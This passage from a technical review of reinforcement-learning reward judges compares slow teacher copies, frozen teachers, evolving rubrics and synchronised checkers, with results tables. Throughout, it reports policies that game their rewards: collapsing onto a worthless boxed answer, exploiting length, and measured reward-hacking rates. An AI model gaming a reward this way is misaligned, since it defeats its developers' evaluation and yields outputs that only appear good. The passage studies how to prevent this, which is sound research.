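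In the earlier model of a drifting judge, slowing the judge delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. A delay may be enough in Sarr's experiment, because the policy soon becomes nearly deterministic and stops exploring, and the final result is better if it finds better outputs before then. But a judge that updates a tenth as often also gets a tenth as much training in a run of the same length. Sarr reports no run in which the judge updated every time with a tenth of the learning rate, so the pauses themselves may not matter.

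### Slow copies

A slow copy, the moving average of the policy's past weights, changes slightly at every step. If each update keeps a share m of the old copy, the starting weights still make up mᵗ of it after t updates. That share takes about 6,900 updates to halve at m = 0.9999, compared with about 69 at m = 0.99.

*Co-rewarding* uses both values, raising m from 0.99 to 0.9999 along a cosine curve during training, so the copy follows the policy fairly quickly at first and hardly moves at the end. The starting model still makes up about 36% of the copy after a 200-step run and about 22% after a 300-step run. The runs lasted between 100 and 330 steps, too short to show what happens once a copy has fully caught up with its policy.

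The slow copy acts as a teacher. It solves each problem eight times, its most common answer becomes the label, and GRPO rewards the policy for matching that label. Training with the slow copy stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO, the two main sets of training problems. Ordinary majority voting, in which the policy's own answers set the label, collapsed on both, while the variant with reworded questions was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

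The speed of these collapses may explain why a lag helps. In Joarder and colleagues' experiment with agreement as the reward, accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero within 20 steps. At m = 0.99, only 18% of a copy's weights would come from those 20 steps. If the policy suddenly starts answering 0 to every problem, the copy will probably keep giving its old answers, and the policy will get no reward for the change. In that case the lag prevents the collapse instead of postponing it. The lag doesn't protect against an error that the copy already makes.

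The next table shows accuracy on MATH500. The frozen teacher is the starting model, used throughout training.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Policy's own majority | Frozen teacher | Slow copy | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 72.4% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 72.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 39.2% | 46.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
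| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 39.2% | 42.8% | 45.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% |

Training with the frozen teacher gave 55% to 81% of the gain from the slow copy, so most of the improvement did not depend on updating the teacher. But when Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on DAPO, the frozen teacher's labels stayed about 25% accurate, while the slow copy's steadily improved. Each figure in the table has a sampling error of about 2 points, so no single row is strong evidence, but the slow copy did better than the frozen teacher in all four rows.

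The figures for the policy's own majority were evidently measured before the collapse, so they make ordinary voting look better than it would at the end of a run. *Co-rewarding* reports scores for Qwen3-4B-Base from before and after the collapse. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 2.8% on MATH500, but only from 53.0% to 52.8% on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code. The model had learned to put a worthless final answer in the required box and had kept most of its other abilities. When rewarding self-certainty caused the collapse, CRUX accuracy fell from 50.1% to 8.1%.

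*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a slowly updated copy of the policy only a quarter of the votes. Of 32 answers to a problem, 24 come from the policy and eight from the copy. Suppose all eight of the copy's answers are 408, which is correct, and the policy's are split between 408 and 418. The wrong answer, 418, wins if the policy gives it more than 16 times, so the copy can overrule only a narrow majority of the policy's answers.

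This was enough to keep Qwen3-4B-Base stable on MATH. The model started at 61.5% on MATH500. With ordinary voting, it peaked at 79.2% and ended at 47.5%, whereas with the slow copy it ended at 79.7%. The 79.2% peak came from a run with 64 answers per problem. With 32 answers, ordinary voting peaked at 74.1%. Sampling more answers delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

Bai and colleagues also tried discarding answers with unusually low entropy before the vote, which changed the final MATH500 result by only 0.05 points. They did not test whether using a frozen copy as the second voter would also have prevented the collapse.

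### Changing the criteria and keeping the weights

When a judge follows written criteria, developers can change what it rewards without retraining it. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, keep a judge of 1.7 billion parameters frozen and train an 8-billion-parameter model to write criteria for each question. The same 8-billion-parameter model, with a different prompt, is also the policy. For 50 steps, the policy learns from the judge's scores under the current criteria. For the next 50, the criteria writer learns from pairs of answers in which one counts as better. Its reward is

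0.7 × (judge's score for the better answer − its score for the worse one) + 0.3 if the format is valid.

Criteria that lead the judge to score the two answers 0.8 and 0.3 would therefore earn 0.65.

The policy supplies all the pairs, which come in three kinds:

- A current answer counts as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier.
- An answer to the real question counts as better than an answer to a question that the policy has guessed from the first answer.
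- An answer written with the criteria in view counts as better than one written without them.

All of these labels come from inside the loop. The first kind is the riskiest because it assumes that training improves the answers. Roe and colleagues' DPO runs also treated the newest answers as the best, and amplified several traits. If the policy's answers are getting longer, criteria that reward length will separate new answers from old ones whether or not the extra length helps.

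Even so, the policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, most of which have answer keys. It averaged 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and 67.5% when the untrained 8-billion-parameter model did. An ordinary reward model with a high score on a preference benchmark (86.4% on RewardBench 2) produced the weakest policy, at 59.7%.

The conference version of this work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reports an average of 70.0% with a frozen judge of 0.6 billion parameters. Alternating between training the policy and training the criteria writer gave 69.5%, compared with 68.4% to 68.7% when the criteria writer was trained first and then frozen. Part of this difference of about one point may come from the training pairs rather than from updating the criteria, because comparisons with earlier answers are possible only when the policy is changing.

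Such a small judge can work because the trained criteria often contain the solution, including the intermediate values a correct answer should reach, so the judge only has to check whether they appear. The criteria writer sees the question but not the answer, so this method is close to commit-first judging and fails in the same way when the writer's solution is wrong. Because the writer and the policy share weights, they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

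*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates the judge's criteria, how the judge turns them into a score (for example with a scale, a checklist or deductions for faults), and how several scores are combined into one. The weights of the scoring model, Qwen3.5-27B, stay fixed. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4, a model from outside the loop, looks for failures in recent answers and their scores and proposes changes. The method then rescores the same answers under each proposal and adopts the proposal only if it corrects the failure and preserves scores that were already sound.

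The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Each score is the average from three language-model judges that took no part in training.

| Reward system | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| The final EvoRS system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| The whole system changes (EvoRS) | 57.0 | 65.7 |

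When the researchers used EvoRS's final system from the start of training, it did hardly better than simple fixed criteria. The benefit therefore came from changing the system during training, not from finding a better one. This may be because each revision blocks an exploit that the policy has just developed, whereas a new policy trained against the final system has the whole run to find another exploit. Removing the test that rejects unhelpful changes lowered the role-play score by 1.8 points.

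On writing, all the trained policies in the table are within a point of each other. The final judges may also share some of GPT-5.4's preferences, especially GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same developer. A separate blind check for known forms of reward hacking gives some further support for EvoRS. The rate of reward hacking on writing was 7.7% before training, 13.8% after training with fixed criteria and 6.5% after training with EvoRS.

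### A judge that keeps pace with the policy

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, found an advantage in updating the judge at every step. The policy they train is itself a grader. It reads an answer and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning and gives a YES or NO verdict on each criterion. A copy of the same model, called the checker, acts as the judge. It scores the policy's reasoning, and that score is the only reward. After each training step, the checker receives the policy's new weights, like a slow copy with m set to zero.

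The first version failed because the checker also gave YES or NO verdicts. Training made YES more likely in both roles. This change to the checker pushed the reward towards its maximum while the accuracy of the evaluations stalled. The researchers fixed this by having the checker give a score from 0 to 4 instead.

With this change, accuracy on a human-verified test set rose by 12.9 points for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, 5.2 points for a Gemma model and 3.9 points for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Liu and colleagues report that, for the 9-billion-parameter model, the synchronised checker worked better than either a frozen copy of the starting model or a separate 27-billion-parameter checker.

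The set-up avoids one difficulty of ordinary loops, because the answers being graded and the criteria are fixed in advance. Even so, the improvement did not last indefinitely. Late in training, the policy's verdicts on the hard criteria in the test set were still becoming more accurate, but the checker's scores were getting worse. The researchers warn that training past this point harms performance on other kinds of task, so they use a stopping rule based on

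V = (A + 2(1 − e))/3.

A is the share of the policy's verdicts that are correct, and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of its four-point range. Both are measured on 100 human-verified prompts whose labels are never used to compute the reward. The checker's error counts double because GRPO learns from differences between scores, and if two scores are each off by e, their difference can be off by as much as 2e.

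If A rises from 0.70 to 0.76 while e rises from 0.20 to 0.26, V falls from 0.767 to 0.747. The rule then selects the earlier model, even though its verdicts were less accurate.

The rule can also raise a false alarm. If the checker starts scoring everything one point too high, e can rise by 0.25 and V can fall by 0.17, even though the extra point cancels out in GRPO and doesn't change training. The test set has only about 250 verdicts, which gives A a sampling error of nearly 3 points, so a change like the one in the example could be noise. The gain of 12.9 points is probably a little too high, because the same set was used to choose the stopping point. The gains that Liu and colleagues report on four separate benchmarks are better evidence that the grader improved.

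Other researchers have used outside evidence only to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues needed true answers for just 1% of their problems, and Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2. A stopping rule needs few labels because it only has to identify the best model so far, but it can't correct the mistakes that model has already learned.

### When a fast judge helps

The leader–follower analysis of retrained judges assumes that the judge refits completely after every policy update, but Sarr's results and the slow copies favour a judge that lags behind. This may be because updating the judge quickly helps when its labels come from outside the loop but hurts when the loop generates them.

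It is unclear how often a judge should be updated when outside labels are available. *Cooper* updated its judge at every step using an answer key, and EvoRS can revise its judge every five steps with help from an outside model. Both did better than a fixed judge, but neither study compared update frequencies. Sarr did, with some true labels available, and updating the judge and its correction every ten steps worked better than updating them every step. But that judge was also learning from the policy's data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outside labels.

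Updating a judge can work better than freezing it, even when all the labels come from within the training loop. In *RecurSE*, a synchronised checker beat a frozen one, and in *Co-rewarding*, a slowly updated teacher beat a frozen one.

What a judge has learned before training starts may matter more. The faster the judge is updated, the sooner it replaces that learning with what it learns from its new labels. Fast updates should therefore help when the labels are better than the judge, wherever they come from.

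The earlier two-output model can illustrate this, with one output correct and the other wrong. In each round, the judge moves a fraction β of the way towards its labels. Labels from inside the loop follow the policy's preference, while outside labels always favour the correct output by one point. The judge starts out preferring one of the outputs by half a point.

| Source of labels | Policy at the start | Judge initially prefers | Fast judge (β = 0.5) | Slow judge (β = 0.05) |
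|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 30% correct | Correct output | Ends wrong | Ends correct |
| Inside | 70% correct | Wrong output | Ends correct | Ends wrong |
| Outside | 30% correct | Wrong output | Over 95% correct by round 7 | Over 95% correct by round 26 |

In the first row, the slow judge keeps its correct preference long enough for the policy to start producing mostly correct outputs, after which the labels are also correct. The fast judge has learned the policy's error by round 3. The second row reverses this, with a policy that starts out better than its judge. With outside labels, both judges end up correct, but the slow one first drives the policy to about 95% wrong outputs. A real policy might lose its diversity at that point and never recover.

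The judge's update speed doesn't affect which equilibria are stable, but it can determine which one the training loop reaches when the judge and the policy initially disagree.

Sarr's experiment resembles the first row, because the judge had learned something about true quality before training began. In *Co-rewarding*, the teacher and the policy start identical. The policy first improves and later risks a sudden collapse, so a moderate lag lets the teacher pick up the improvement without following the collapse. *RecurSE* fits if training soon made the checker better than its starting version. Its advantage over the 27-billion-parameter checker is harder to explain, since a larger model should normally give better scores. Perhaps a checker that keeps pace with the policy is better at telling the policy's current evaluations apart, which GRPO needs.

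The leader–follower analysis mostly concerns labels that reflect true value, as in the third row, so it doesn't conflict with the case for slow judges elsewhere. But good labels alone don't make rapid refitting safe, as Gauthier and colleagues showed in their simulation with a short memory of answers. A judge that adapts quickly to recent answers can lose accuracy on older ones, so it needs labelled examples of both.
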